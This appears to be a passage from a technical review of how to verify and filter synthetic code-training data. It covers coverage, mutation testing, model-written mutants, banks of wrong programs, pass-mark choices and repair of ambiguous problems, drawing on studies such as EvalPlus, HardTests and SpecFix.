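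### Coverage

A test can't detect a fault in code that it never runs, so low coverage clearly shows a gap. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests catch faults, because a test can run code without checking the result. As Huang, Harman and colleagues point out in *Ockhamareto* (2026), a test that only asserts that a function returns something can run much of the function but do little to distinguish correct behaviour from faulty behaviour.

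Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs with 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code. They drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests from the developers' tests, then measured each suite's coverage and the share of planted faults it detected. Across suites of all sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of faults detected ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

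A larger test suite usually covers more code and detects more faults. When the researchers compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was mostly low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, a library for office documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than counting the lines that ran.

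KodCode requires 100% branch coverage, which removes test suites that don't run every branch of the solution. All the remaining suites have the same coverage, so it can't be used to tell which of them catch more wrong programs.

### Planting faults

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward set out the reasoning behind mutation testing in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). The engineer first runs the suite on the original program, which has to pass. A tool then makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus sign or a "less than" into a "less than or equal". These copies are the mutants. The tool runs the suite on each one and counts the mutant as detected if at least one test fails. If *M* is the number of mutants, *D* the number detected and *Q* the number that behave exactly like the original, then

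mutation score = *D* / (*M* − *Q*).

Each surviving mutant that differs from the original shows the engineer a missing test.

The method assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so that real mistakes are small departures from a correct program. It also assumes the coupling effect, meaning that tests that detect all the simple faults will also detect most of the complex ones. Neither assumption was about language models, and the first is doubtful when a model picks the wrong algorithm altogether.

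A mutant that behaves like the original program for every input is called an equivalent mutant, and no test can detect it. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that adds one to a counter and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing the condition to "10 or more" has no effect, because the counter always reaches 10 before it can exceed 10. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, and checking mutants by hand is slow. Inozemtseva and Holmes took a common shortcut and treated every mutant that the developers' full suite missed as equivalent. By that rule, 0.4% of mutants were equivalent in one program and 35% in another, but some of the 35% were surely real faults that the developers' tests missed.

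Programs in a training set are usually short, so the builder can run the original and the surviving mutant on every small input and on many random ones. If their outputs differ on any input, the builder can use that input in a new test. If the outputs never differ, the mutant is probably equivalent to the original.

### Five mutants of the meetings program

The program that counts overlapping meetings is small enough to test this way by hand. Suppose its suite has three tests:

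- Meetings from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12 give 2.
- No meetings give 0.
- Meetings from 9 to 10 and from 11 to 12 give 1.

The suite reaches full branch coverage. The table shows how it performs on five mutants.

| Change to the program | Effect on the three tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The best count starts at 1 | Returns 1 for no meetings | Detected |
| The program returns the result plus one | Returns 3, 1 and 2 | Detected |
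| The counter subtracts each change instead of adding it | Returns 0 for both pairs of meetings | Detected |
| `current > best` becomes `current >= best` | None, and none for any other input | Equivalent |
| Starts come before ends at equal times | None | Survives |

The equivalent mutant replaces the best count with an equal number, which changes nothing. Without it, the tests detect 3 of 4 mutants, a mutation score of 75%. Counting it would wrongly lower the score to 60%. A single test with one meeting from 9 to 11 would also reach full branch coverage but detect only two of the four mutants.

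The last mutant survives because no meeting in the suite starts exactly when another ends. A test with meetings from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11 detects it, because the expected output is 1 and the mutant returns 2. With this test added, the score is 4 out of 4.

That score is not evidence that 1 is the right answer. Suppose the problem's author meant that meetings touching at 10 do overlap. A model that read the problem this way would write a solution that puts starts first and a test that expects 2. The mutant would be the version that puts ends first, the new test would detect it, and the score would again be 4 out of 4. Mutation testing compares the tests with the solution, so either reading gets a perfect score as long as the solution and the tests share it.

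A perfect score also depends on the choice of mutants. A sixth mutant that subtracts 2 instead of 1 at the end of each meeting would pass all four tests. Catching it requires a test in which one meeting ends before two overlapping meetings begin, such as 9 to 10, 11 to 13 and 12 to 14. The correct answer for that test is 2, but the mutant returns 1.

### How well mutants represent real faults

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants. They then formed 480 pairs of developer-written test suites. In each pair, the suites differed by one test that exposed the real fault. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, adding that test should also raise the mutation score.

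The mutation score rose in 362 of the pairs (75%), whereas statement coverage rose in only 222 (46%). Among the 258 pairs with no change in coverage, the mutation score still rose in 59%, so it detects improvements that coverage misses. In a separate analysis of suites written by test-generation tools, the mutation score also correlated more strongly than coverage with the detection of real faults.

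However, when coverage stayed the same, the test that exposed the real fault detected only two additional mutants on average. For a program with 200 mutants, a suite that misses such a fault can score just one percentage point lower. A builder who accepts every suite that detects more than 90% of mutants may therefore accept many that miss a realistic mistake. The builder would learn more from reading the surviving mutants than from the score.

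For 27% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault detected no additional mutants. Just and colleagues judged that better rules for making mutants would help with some of these, but not with 63, about 17% of all the faults. In 37 of the 63, the developers had to rework or simplify the algorithm. The coin solution is a mistake of this kind, because taking the largest coin first is a different method from comparing all the combinations, and changing a single symbol cannot turn one into the other.

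Later work disputed how strong the correlation is. A 2018 study, reviewed in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), used 231 of the same faults and drew random test suites of fixed sizes. Among suites of equal size, the correlation between mutation score and real-fault detection was negligible to weak. Chen and colleagues, who include Just and Holmes, argue that holding size fixed is the wrong experiment. They say that engineers add tests to meet a goal, so pursuing the goal makes the suite larger, and that nobody builds suites by drawing tests at random.

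In their data, test suites selected to detect all the mutants found more real faults than suites selected for full coverage, but were also substantially larger. The extra tests usually take little compute for a dataset of short programs, so its builder can accept larger suites more easily than a company with a huge codebase can.

A stricter definition of resemblance gives lower figures. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults, considering how many tests failed and why. Only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half the faults had at least one such mutant.

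Faults that people plant by hand may be even less typical. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, whereas hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. The finding is tentative because the real faults all came from one program of about 6,000 lines, but it is a reason to be cautious about asking a language model to plant "subtle" bugs.

### Mutants written by models

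The benchmark EvalPlus (2023) showed how many mistakes small test suites let through. HumanEval had an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and MBPP had 3. EvalPlus altered existing inputs to make new ones and ran a reference solution to get the outputs, which expanded HumanEval's tests by a factor of about 80 and MBPP's by about 35. The added tests exposed wrong programs that had counted as correct. Models' pass rates dropped by 15% as a result, according to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

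*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) used both the small and the large suites to study mutants written by language models. A model was given the problem statement, the correct solution and the original small suite, and asked to introduce a subtle bug that the suite would miss. A mutant counted as a confirmed fault missed by the small suite if it passed that suite but failed at least one EvalPlus test. The table shows the share of mutants that met this condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the five models, wrote the mutants in the first two rows, and a conventional rule-based tool made those in the third.

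| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Seeing the tests made a large difference because the model could look for inputs they left out. A model that didn't see them mostly wrote bugs that the small suite already caught. Feedback could replace much of that information. Gemini's success rate on HumanEval without seeing the tests in advance rose to 83.5% when it had up to three attempts and was told which test had caught its previous mutant.

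These mutants are useful for finding gaps in the suite that the model saw, but unsuitable for scoring it. The model was asked to evade that suite, so a low mutation score would mostly reflect the model's skill. A builder can add a test for each confirmed fault, then ask for new mutants, and stop when the model produces only equivalent mutants or bugs that the suite catches.

Another 65 of Gemini's mutants also passed the EvalPlus tests. One of the researchers inspected them and judged that nine were equivalent to the original, 49 were real bugs that the tests missed, and seven depended on an unclear problem statement. EvalPlus missed one bug in a function that counts how often one string occurs in another because none of its tests searched for an empty string. One unclear problem was to merge three dictionaries, and its statement didn't specify which value to keep when two had the same key.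 A surviving mutant can therefore reveal an ambiguity like the one about touching meetings, but only if someone reads it before writing a test that accidentally settles the question.

Limited evidence suggests that model-made mutants resemble real faults. Kiele and colleagues cite an earlier study in which these mutants behaved more like real bugs than rule-based mutants did and had a real-fault detection rate 1.8 times as high, although more of them failed to compile and more were duplicates. Kiele and colleagues' own experiment measured how well mutants evade tests but did not compare them with solvers' actual mistakes.

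### Training models to write stronger tests

Models can also learn to write tests that detect mutants. In *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters writes tests one after another and earns a reward only for mutants that no earlier test has detected. A test that detects no new mutants brings a penalty, which grows as the suite gets longer. The researchers chose this reward because extra tests tend to repeat one another. In a trial with CodeRM-8B, an existing test-writing model, the first five of 20 tests accounted for over 85% of the full suite's mutation score.

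One example is a function that decides whether rotating a list can put it in order. A mutant of this function skips rotations by exactly one position. CodeRM-8B's tests used longer lists that need either no rotation or a rotation by more than one position, so the mutant passed. The trained model's test used the list [2, 1], which needs a rotation by one, and the mutant failed.

On the EvalPlus version of HumanEval, training raised the mutation score from CodeRM-8B's 45.5% to 74.0%, with 6.1 tests per problem instead of 7.6. But the tests matched the correct solution only 74.9% of the time, so many would reject a correct program.

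The benefit was also much smaller when Zhu and colleagues used the tests to pick the best of ten programs written by Llama-3-8B. They found a correct program for 48.8% of the 164 problems with the new tests and 45.7% with CodeRM-8B's tests, a difference of five problems. When they chose from 20 programs, the difference fell to two. Incorrect expected outputs may explain part of the gap between the two measures. The gap may also exist because Llama's real mistakes differed from the mutants, which the training environment made by changing operators and constants.

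Huang and colleagues have since improved on the method. Their model writes the whole suite in one reply, and training gives extra credit to individual tests that detect new mutants. On a separate benchmark, the model detected 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests, while MIST-RL detected 31.3% with 4.7. They also measured how many tests each of 100 functions needed before further tests added little. The median was three, but the number ranged from one to 14, and neither function length nor complexity predicted it. A pipeline that writes the same number of tests for every problem will therefore test some problems too little.

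In this training, a fifth of the basic reward depends on the tests passing on the reference solution, and the rest depends on the tests detecting mutants of that solution. If the reference solution is wrong, the model earns its reward by writing tests that enforce the mistake.

### Banks of wrong programs

Programming contests are a large source of programs with real mistakes. The contest site's judge marks each submission as correct or wrong, often using private tests. These verdicts come from outside the suite being evaluated, so a builder can use them to find wrong programs that the suite accepts and correct programs that it rejects.

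*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents HardTests, a dataset of 26,600 contest problems with new tests. One of its examples shows why random inputs are often too easy. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root, and a slow solution walks the whole path for each node. This solution finishes in time on a random tree, where the paths are short, but exceeds the time limit on a tree that forms one long chain.

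GPT-4o wrote a few small inputs directly, as in many earlier pipelines, and wrote programs to generate larger ones. For problems with a small set of possible answers, such as yes or no, it wrote a separate generator for each answer. It then described several flawed solutions to each problem and wrote generators for inputs that should make them fail or run too slowly. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions, two of which had to agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

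To test the suites, the researchers collected programs already known to be correct or incorrect. Three models each wrote ten programs per problem for 1,253 problems, and for a separate sample of 800 problems the programs were human submissions. The table gives each suite's precision, which is the share of the programs it accepts that are correct. Precision also depends on the share of tested programs that were correct, so only suites in the same row can be compared fairly.

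| Who wrote the programs | Tests from TACO | GPT-4o's direct inputs only | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 42.4% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% | 53.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 80.9% | 93.2% |
| People | 81.5% | 62.7% | 79.1% |

Inputs small enough to write by hand work much worse on hard problems than they do on average. At the highest difficulty level, only 8% of the Qwen 7B programs that passed GPT-4o's direct inputs were correct, compared with 56% of those that passed the full HardTests suite. He et al. compare the direct inputs to the method behind KodCode, although KodCode's exercises are mostly easier than these problems.

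HardTests rejected more wrong programs than the older TACO tests when the programs came from any of the three models, but not when people wrote them. Part of the explanation is that 30.0% of the models' wrong programs failed because they were too slow, compared with 14.9% of people's, and large inputs are particularly good at catching slow programs. HardTests also accepted more correct programs in every comparison, between 92% and 96%, while TACO accepted only 75% to 81%. But a builder who tested the suites only on model-written programs would have concluded that HardTests was better at rejecting every kind of wrong program.

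Models are especially bad at writing inputs that expose slow programs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) compared 15 models, and the best, Qwen3-32B, scored 43.8% overall. It scored 52.2% on programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% on programs that exceeded the time limit. Human experts did substantially better than any model.

### One missed program is enough

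Ma and colleagues use two measures for banks of this kind. The detection rate is the share of wrong programs that a test suite rejects. Verifier accuracy is the share of problems whose suite rejects every wrong program in the bank. The second measure matters more for RLVR, because a model that makes thousands of attempts has many chances to find a wrong program that passes.

They tested suites of up to 50 tests on 270 recent contest problems, with about 41 wrong human submissions per problem.

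| How the tests were made | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes inputs and outputs | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Altered inputs, as in EvalPlus | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| A model studies human solutions and failed attempts (SAGA) | 90.6% | 32.6% |

Even the best method missed at least one wrong program on two-thirds of the problems. It caught every wrong program on the other third, but would have done so on fewer than 2% of the problems if its misses had been independent and evenly spread, so the misses must be concentrated on certain problems. Adding wrong programs to the bank can lower verifier accuracy but never raise it, so two suites are comparable only on the same bank.

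SAGA, the researchers' own method, gives a model ten correct human solutions to a problem, along with failed submissions paired with the same person's later correct version. If some of those failed submissions were also in the bank, the results in the last row of the table are too favourable. But a version given only correct solutions still reached 88.0% and 26.1%, well above random inputs, so most of the improvement in detection doesn't depend on the failed submissions.

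Simply adding more random inputs has limited value. Ma and colleagues explain this with the formula for the effective number of correlated voters. If tests have correlation ρ, any number of them is worth at most about 1/ρ independent ones. If each test exposes a wrong program with probability *p*, the detection rate therefore approaches

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/ρ).

With *p* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, 50 tests detect about 85% of wrong programs and 1,000 tests about 89%, which is also the formula's limit. The formula is only an approximation, because enough independent inputs would expose any program that fails on some input the generator can produce, though this may take a very long time. If a generator for the meetings problem draws ten meetings with times between 1 and 1,000,000, the chance that any two of the 20 times are equal is about 0.02%. Drawing times between 1 and 10 makes ties unavoidable and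 exposes the surviving mutant almost at once.

Weak test suites also distort comparisons between models. Ma and colleagues submitted model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. There, 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard problems failed. On 101 problems that LiveCodeBench shares with the researchers' new benchmark, the new benchmark's stronger tests lowered models' average scores by 9.6% relative to LiveCodeBench's tests, and two Qwen models swapped places in the ranking.

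### Why the wrong programs should come from outside the family

The easiest source of wrong programs is the pipeline itself, which discards many failed solutions. But if the builder labels programs as wrong because they failed the tests, the tests will catch 100% of them by definition. To learn what the tests miss, the builder needs wrong programs that passed, which the pipeline has labeled as correct. Finding them requires an independent check, such as a contest site, a trusted human solution or a brute-force program.

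Even with an outside judge, the model family's mistakes are a narrow sample. Ma and colleagues mapped which tests each wrong program failed and found that the models' errors formed tight clusters, while human errors were widely spread. Test suites built mainly from model-written data also missed human errors much more often than model errors. In the repeat of the missile experiment, 18 of the 21 faulty programs by coding agents appear to have failed on the same 419 inputs, so a bank of those 18 programs would contain roughly one mistake.

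Suppose a bank has 100 wrong programs from one model family. Eighty share one flaw, and the other 20 are divided among ten other flaws. A test suite that checks only for the common flaw detects 80% of the programs. On a bank of human-written programs with the same 11 flaws in equal numbers, it detects 9%. If the family that wrote the programs also wrote the tests, the detection rate may be even more misleading, because the suite lacks inputs that expose flaws unfamiliar to the family and the bank lacks programs with those flaws, so the rate doesn't reveal the gap.

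Human mistakes alone are not enough either. In RLVR the suite will mark a model's programs, which are more often too slow than people's and may contain errors that people rarely make. The model's mistakes also change during training, so a bank built beforehand gradually becomes out of date. A good bank therefore combines failures from the model to be trained, as judged by an outside source, with failures from people and other model families. Collections of human failures already exist for old contest problems. Codehacks, for example, gathers inputs that Codeforces contestants used to break one another's solutions.

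A newly written problem has no submissions, so the builder has to produce wrong programs. Models from several families, including weak ones, can attempt the problem, and the builder can check their programs against an outside reference on small inputs. The builder can also write programs that follow likely misreadings of the problem. For the meetings problem, this means two programs, one for each way of treating meetings that touch. If both pass, the suite needs a test with touching meetings, and the problem statement needs a sentence that settles the rule.

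Each test added to catch a wrong program may itself have a wrong expected output, so the builder should rerun all the known correct programs after every addition. The builder should also split the bank of wrong programs in two, using one part to find missing tests and the other to measure the result. A suite improved until it rejects every program in the first part will score 100% on that part, even if it misses other wrong programs. If it then rejects all of 30 unseen wrong programs, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, or higher if several of the 30 contain the same mistake.

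## Recovering good problems that the filters reject

Faulty tests and agreement filters reject many correct programs and good hard problems. A builder can recover some of them by lowering the pass mark, or by finding and fixing the cause of each failure. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much good material the filters reject and how much a model learns from it.

### More tests and fewer hard problems

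In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) varied the tests in a synthetic coding pipeline and measured the effect on the trained model. In most of the experiments, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, solutions and tests. For each version of the filter, the researchers fine-tuned Command 7B, a small base model from Cohere, on 70,000 synthetic items that passed it. Every run also included 70,000 public contest-style items and a little non-code text. The scores are the share of benchmark problems that the model solved at its first attempt, averaged over three training runs.

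Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one raised the average score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it again. The training sets were all the same size, so the drop did not come from having less data. Stricter requirements removed a larger share of the hard problems than of the easy ones, according to difficulty ratings from 1 to 5 by Command A, another Cohere model.

Wrong expected outputs could produce this pattern. Suppose the test writer gets 10% of expected outputs wrong on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, and the errors are independent. A correct solution to an easy problem passes one test with probability 0.9 and all four tests with probability 0.66. For a hard problem, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.24. Among correct solutions that pass the first test, requiring all four therefore rejects about a quarter on easy problems and two-thirds on hard ones.

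Gureja and colleagues also changed the mix of problems directly. A training set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems gave scores 6 points higher than one with 20% hard and 40% easy, although solutions only had to pass 60% of their tests. That gain is twice the gain from the second test. However, Command A rated difficulty by reading the problem and its solution, not by how often solvers failed, so some problems it rated hard may just have had long or elaborate solutions.

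The content of the tests mattered too. The researchers compared three kinds of suite:

- For minimal suites, the test writer saw only the problem statement and wrote at least three tests.
- For structured suites, it also saw a solution and the minimal tests, and aimed for eight tests with more edge cases.
- For contrastive suites, it saw several solutions and wrote tests meant to make at least one of them fail.

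When solutions had to pass every test, scores were 3 points higher with structured suites than with minimal ones, and another point higher with contrastive suites. Larger suites are therefore not always harmful. But the test writer could copy expected outputs from the solution it saw, so structured suites may also have wrongly rejected fewer programs.

Using three models instead of one to write the tests raised scores by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, but lowered them by 1 point in Python and 0.1 points in JavaScript.

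### Lower pass marks

Gureja and colleagues tried pass marks from 0.1 to 1 and found that 0.6 to 0.8 worked best in most of the four programming languages. On LBPP, a benchmark of 633 fairly difficult problems, lowering the pass mark from 1 to 0.7 raised the score by 1 point with structured test suites and by less with contrastive ones, but reduced it by half a point with minimal ones. These differences are small, since one point on LBPP is about six problems.

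A lower pass mark helps because it tolerates a few bad tests. If a suite has eight tests and each expected output is wrong with probability 0.1, a correct program passes all eight only 43% of the time, but it passes at least six 96% of the time. A lower pass mark also lets some wrong programs through. With one test for each amount from 1 to 8, the coin program that takes the largest coin first fails only the test for 6 and scores 0.875, which is above a pass mark of 0.8.

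The pass mark also has to suit the number of tests. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 changed nothing for any minimal suite with exactly three tests, because passing two out of three scores only 0.67.

Repairing the test suite is often better. If solutions from several model families agree but all fail the same test, that test probably has a wrong expected output. Correcting or removing it lets the correct programs pass while still rejecting programs that fail other tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a similar procedure that uses solutions already known to be correct or incorrect. The procedure removes tests that cause many timeouts, then tests that cause other failures, and then decides which problems to drop. Removing tests let some incorrect solutions pass again, so a builder should rerun the known incorrect solutions after each removal.

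Gureja and colleagues also tried replacing the tests with a judge model that read the solutions and picked one it considered correct. Models trained on its choices did about as well as those trained on solutions that passed structured test suites. Only about a third of the selected data overlapped, so a judge may recover good programs that the tests reject. But a judge can also approve mistakes it would make itself.

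All these results come from fine-tuning. In RLVR, a lower pass mark would reward programs that fail some of their tests, and a flawed test would keep penalising correct programs. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports that filtering training problems by the estimated chance of at least one success in 16 attempts improved coding performance after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the improvement to removing problems whose faulty tests rejected correct code. If a builder can't repair such a problem, it should stay out of an RLVR dataset.

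### What programmers found in a sample

Gureja and colleagues had programmers review 300 Python items with minimal test suites, 200 whose solutions had passed and 100 whose solutions had failed. Junior experts judged the tests and wrote more for edge cases and error handling, and two senior experts then corrected and extended this work. Of the synthetic suites, 21% were both correct and complete and 53.6% were correct but incomplete, so missing cases were a more common defect than wrong tests.

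Of the programs that failed the synthetic tests, 49% passed the junior experts' tests. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.07 between the synthetic and expert tests, compared with 0.77 between the junior and senior experts.

A kappa of 0.07 implies that the synthetic tests were poor at separating good programs from bad ones. If about 49% of the programs they rejected passed the senior experts' tests, then about 57% of the programs they accepted did, a difference of only about 8 percentage points.

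Other pipelines may do better, because these suites were the simplest of the three kinds. Some programs may also have failed the experts' tests because those tests checked error handling that the problem statement never specified. But wrong expected outputs don't explain most of the disagreement, since kappa was still only 0.09 among items whose synthetic tests were correct.

### Correct solutions and hard problems

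In another experiment, Gureja and colleagues collected a passing and a failing solution to each of about 41,000 problems, then trained one model on the passing solutions and another on the failing ones. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher. Those solutions passed 85% of their tests on average, and the failing ones passed 5%. Correctness matters, but this experiment compared mostly working programs with almost entirely broken ones, so it doesn't show how much harm comes from training on a program that fails one test in eight.

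The result can reverse when the problems differ. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on solutions to contest problems and measured its performance on LiveCodeBench.

| Training solutions | Number | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3 |

The failing solutions did better because they came from harder problems. Together, the two experiments suggest that a hard problem can be useful for fine-tuning even when its solution is wrong, but that a correct solution to the same problem is better. A builder should therefore try to keep the problem and replace the solution.

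Evidence from other datasets is mixed. *Hint Tuning* (2026) trained a model on 1,000 reasoning traces and got 50.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, compared with 43.3% when it used only the 421 traces with correct answers. The filter had mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems. But the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and the gap is only two of the contest's 30 questions. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes extensive experiments for the OpenThoughts3 dataset in which no answer filter was significantly better than keeping everything.

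*Co-PatcheR* (2025) found the opposite for software repair, where wrong answers in the training data hurt a small model. The researchers suspect that models have seen plenty of mathematics before fine-tuning, so new examples mainly teach them how to structure their reasoning. Repair tasks are less familiar, so the model also needs correct examples to learn the content. If so, wrong solutions do the most damage on unfamiliar problems, where models are also least likely to write correct ones.

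Hard problems are also more likely to contain errors themselves. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-27B write new mathematics problems with answers, and had a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, try each one 16 times. They kept problems on which between 10% and 90% of attempts matched Gemma-2-27B's answer, and used the matching attempts as training solutions. They estimated how many problems were valid by checking whether Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the same answers on a sample. Problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved less often were less likely to be valid.

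Training on harder problems still helped. Training on about 33,000 problems with an average solve rate of 20% led to a score over 2.5 points higher on the MATH benchmark than training on about as many with an average of 80%. However, the filter had already removed most of the generated problems because the smaller model never solved them. The experiment therefore supports keeping problems that a solver sometimes gets right, but it provides no evidence that those it never gets right are worth recovering.

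### Sorting the rejected problems

A problem may fail a filter because it is broken, ambiguous, too hard for the solver or unfamiliar to it. The table gives the main sign of each cause and what to do about it.

| Likely cause | Main sign | What else can look the same | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | No valid solution | A very hard problem | Discard it, unless only the tests are wrong |
| Ambiguous | Two stable rival answers | A clear problem with one tempting mistake | Rewrite the statement |
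| Too hard for the solver | Scattered answers | A broken problem | Make more attempts or use a stronger solver |
| Unfamiliar | Answers that change under paraphrase | An ambiguous problem | Send it to a person |

None of these signs is conclusive, so the builder should keep all the sampled answers and test results for each rejected problem, and start with the checks that take the least work.

Scripts can remove many broken problems without further diagnosis. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), where a model writes practice problems for itself, the largest group of rejects had invalid output. Others timed out, crashed, or had too few tests or duplicates.

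A well-formed problem can still have no solution. For example, "Find two prime numbers that add up to 11" has none, because one number would have to be 2 and the other 9, which is not prime. If the verifier expects a pair, every attempt fails, just as it might on a very hard problem. Exhaustive search can settle small cases. For larger problems, a builder may have to give up after several strong solvers fail, without proving that no solution exists.

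Before discarding a problem, the builder should check whether only its tests are wrong. *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to create programming problems by altering or combining existing exercises. The model wrote a solution and tests for each problem, then revised both using the results of running them. The rejected problems included some that asked for exact numbers, such as the *n*th Delannoy number, which counts certain paths across a grid. GPT-4o often found the right method for these but wrote the wrong values in the tests. A slow, exhaustive program could compute the correct values, so that the problem could be kept.

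When two answers keep recurring, the problem statement may be ambiguous, with two possible readings. For programming problems, the builder can group solutions by their outputs and find a small input on which the groups differ. In the meetings problem, one meeting that ends at 10 and another that starts at 10 are enough to show that the statement lacks a rule for meetings that touch. When a model wrote the problem, nobody intended a particular reading, so the builder can choose either one, add the missing rule, and generate new solutions and tests from the revised statement.

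*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecFix, a system that automates this kind of repair. A model writes 20 programs, and the system groups them by behaviour and checks them against the examples in the problem statement. It selects the largest group that satisfies every example, or repairs a program if no group does. The model then makes a small change to the statement so that it describes the selected behaviour and rules out the rejected behaviours.

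SpecFix changed about 24% of the statements in two sets of Python exercises. On the changed problems, the average share of correct programs rose from about 46% to 61%. When Jia and colleagues instead asked a model to find and resolve ambiguities, accuracy fell for all three models on both sets. Statements repaired with one model usually helped the other models too, so most repairs were not specific to the model that made them.

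The examples in the statement were more useful than the rival answers. In one experiment with GPT-4o, reducing the number of rival behaviours improved accuracy by 0.9%, making programs match the examples improved it by 4.2%, and doing both improved it by 6.8%. One problem required removing "repeating" connections from a graph. This could mean removing every connection that appears more than once, or keeping one copy of each. The example matched only the first reading, but all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 followed the second. An agreement filter would have accepted their answer, so builders should check examples even when the programs agree.

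Garg and colleagues used a simpler repair. After filtering, they had GPT-4o rewrite each problem statement to specify how to handle unusual cases that the tests covered, such as whether an empty list should give −1 or no value. Accuracy rose by 5% to 15% for most of the models they tested. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, went from 57% to 67% on problems based on MBPP. The benefit was less reliable on problems based on LeetCode exercises, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 45% to 42%.

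The researchers inspected 100 rewritten problems from each dataset and found that no rewrite had changed the core question. But this method can turn a wrong test's expected answer into a rule of the problem. The builder should correct any test that contradicts the original statement, and use rewrites only to settle questions that the statement left open.

**Problems that are too hard.** Scattered answers, with no common alternative to the reference answer, suggest that the solver doesn't know how to solve the problem. More attempts can help if it succeeds occasionally. A solver that is right 5% of the time will fail its first 16 attempts with probability 0.44, but will succeed at least once in the next 64 with probability 0.96. But as with KodCode's repeated attempts, stopping at the first match gives a shared mistake more chances to pass. A stronger solver from another family should therefore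 confirm the answer without seeing the earlier attempts.

A recovered problem should not immediately become a starting point for new ones. Havrilla and colleagues reused the hardest problems that met their limits to generate further problems, and models trained on the resulting datasets performed worse than models trained on datasets based only on the original human-written problems. They suggest that invalid problems produced more invalid problems. Garg and colleagues reused failed problems as starting points to increase variety, but the new problems had to pass the filter.

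**Unfamiliar problems.** A solver that relies on familiar wording instead of understanding the task may change its answer when a question is paraphrased. *On-Policy Self-Training* treats such a change as a sign of ambiguity and rejects the question, but the change alone doesn't show whether the question was ambiguous or the solver was relying on its wording.

One way to investigate a rejected problem is to sample several answers to the original and to each paraphrase. If the answers vary as much within one wording as between wordings, the problem is probably too hard. If each wording has its own stable answer, a person can check whether the original allows both readings and whether the paraphrase kept its meaning. If the original has only one reasonable reading, the solver's knowledge is more likely at fault, and the person can work out the answer or write a reference solution. No study has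 tested this diagnosis directly.

Rejecting unstable questions seems to improve training data. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, wrote its own questions and trained on them. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 37.5 to 42.7 with no filter. It reached 45.4 with a filter that kept only questions whose answers the model could reproduce in a fresh context and after a paraphrase. The score rose to 47.7 when the filter also dropped questions that the model already answered consistently. The experiment did not separate the effect of paraphrasing from that of the fresh context, or test whether any rejected questions were worth repairing.

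How many wrong answers a recovered set can contain without much harm to training depends on the training method. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, one copy of the model sees the question with the stored answer and its reasoning. A second copy sees only the question and learns from the first copy's word probabilities. With the filters off, replacing 75% of the answers with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.9 points. The same replacement lowered the score by 5.7 points when the model was fine-tuned directly on the answers, leaving it below the untrained model.

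### How little is known about unfamiliar problems

The most direct evidence that filters remove unfamiliar problems comes from *InfoSynth*. Garg and colleagues represented each problem statement as a list of numbers and measured how far the distribution of new problems was from that of the original exercises. Filtering and rewriting together reduced this distance, which the researchers attribute to models struggling with problems unlike those in their training data. About 539 of 1,002 problems based on MBPP remained, but only 163 of 997 based on LeetCode. (The paper lists these as the numbers removed, but its accuracy percentages only fit if they are the numbers kept.)

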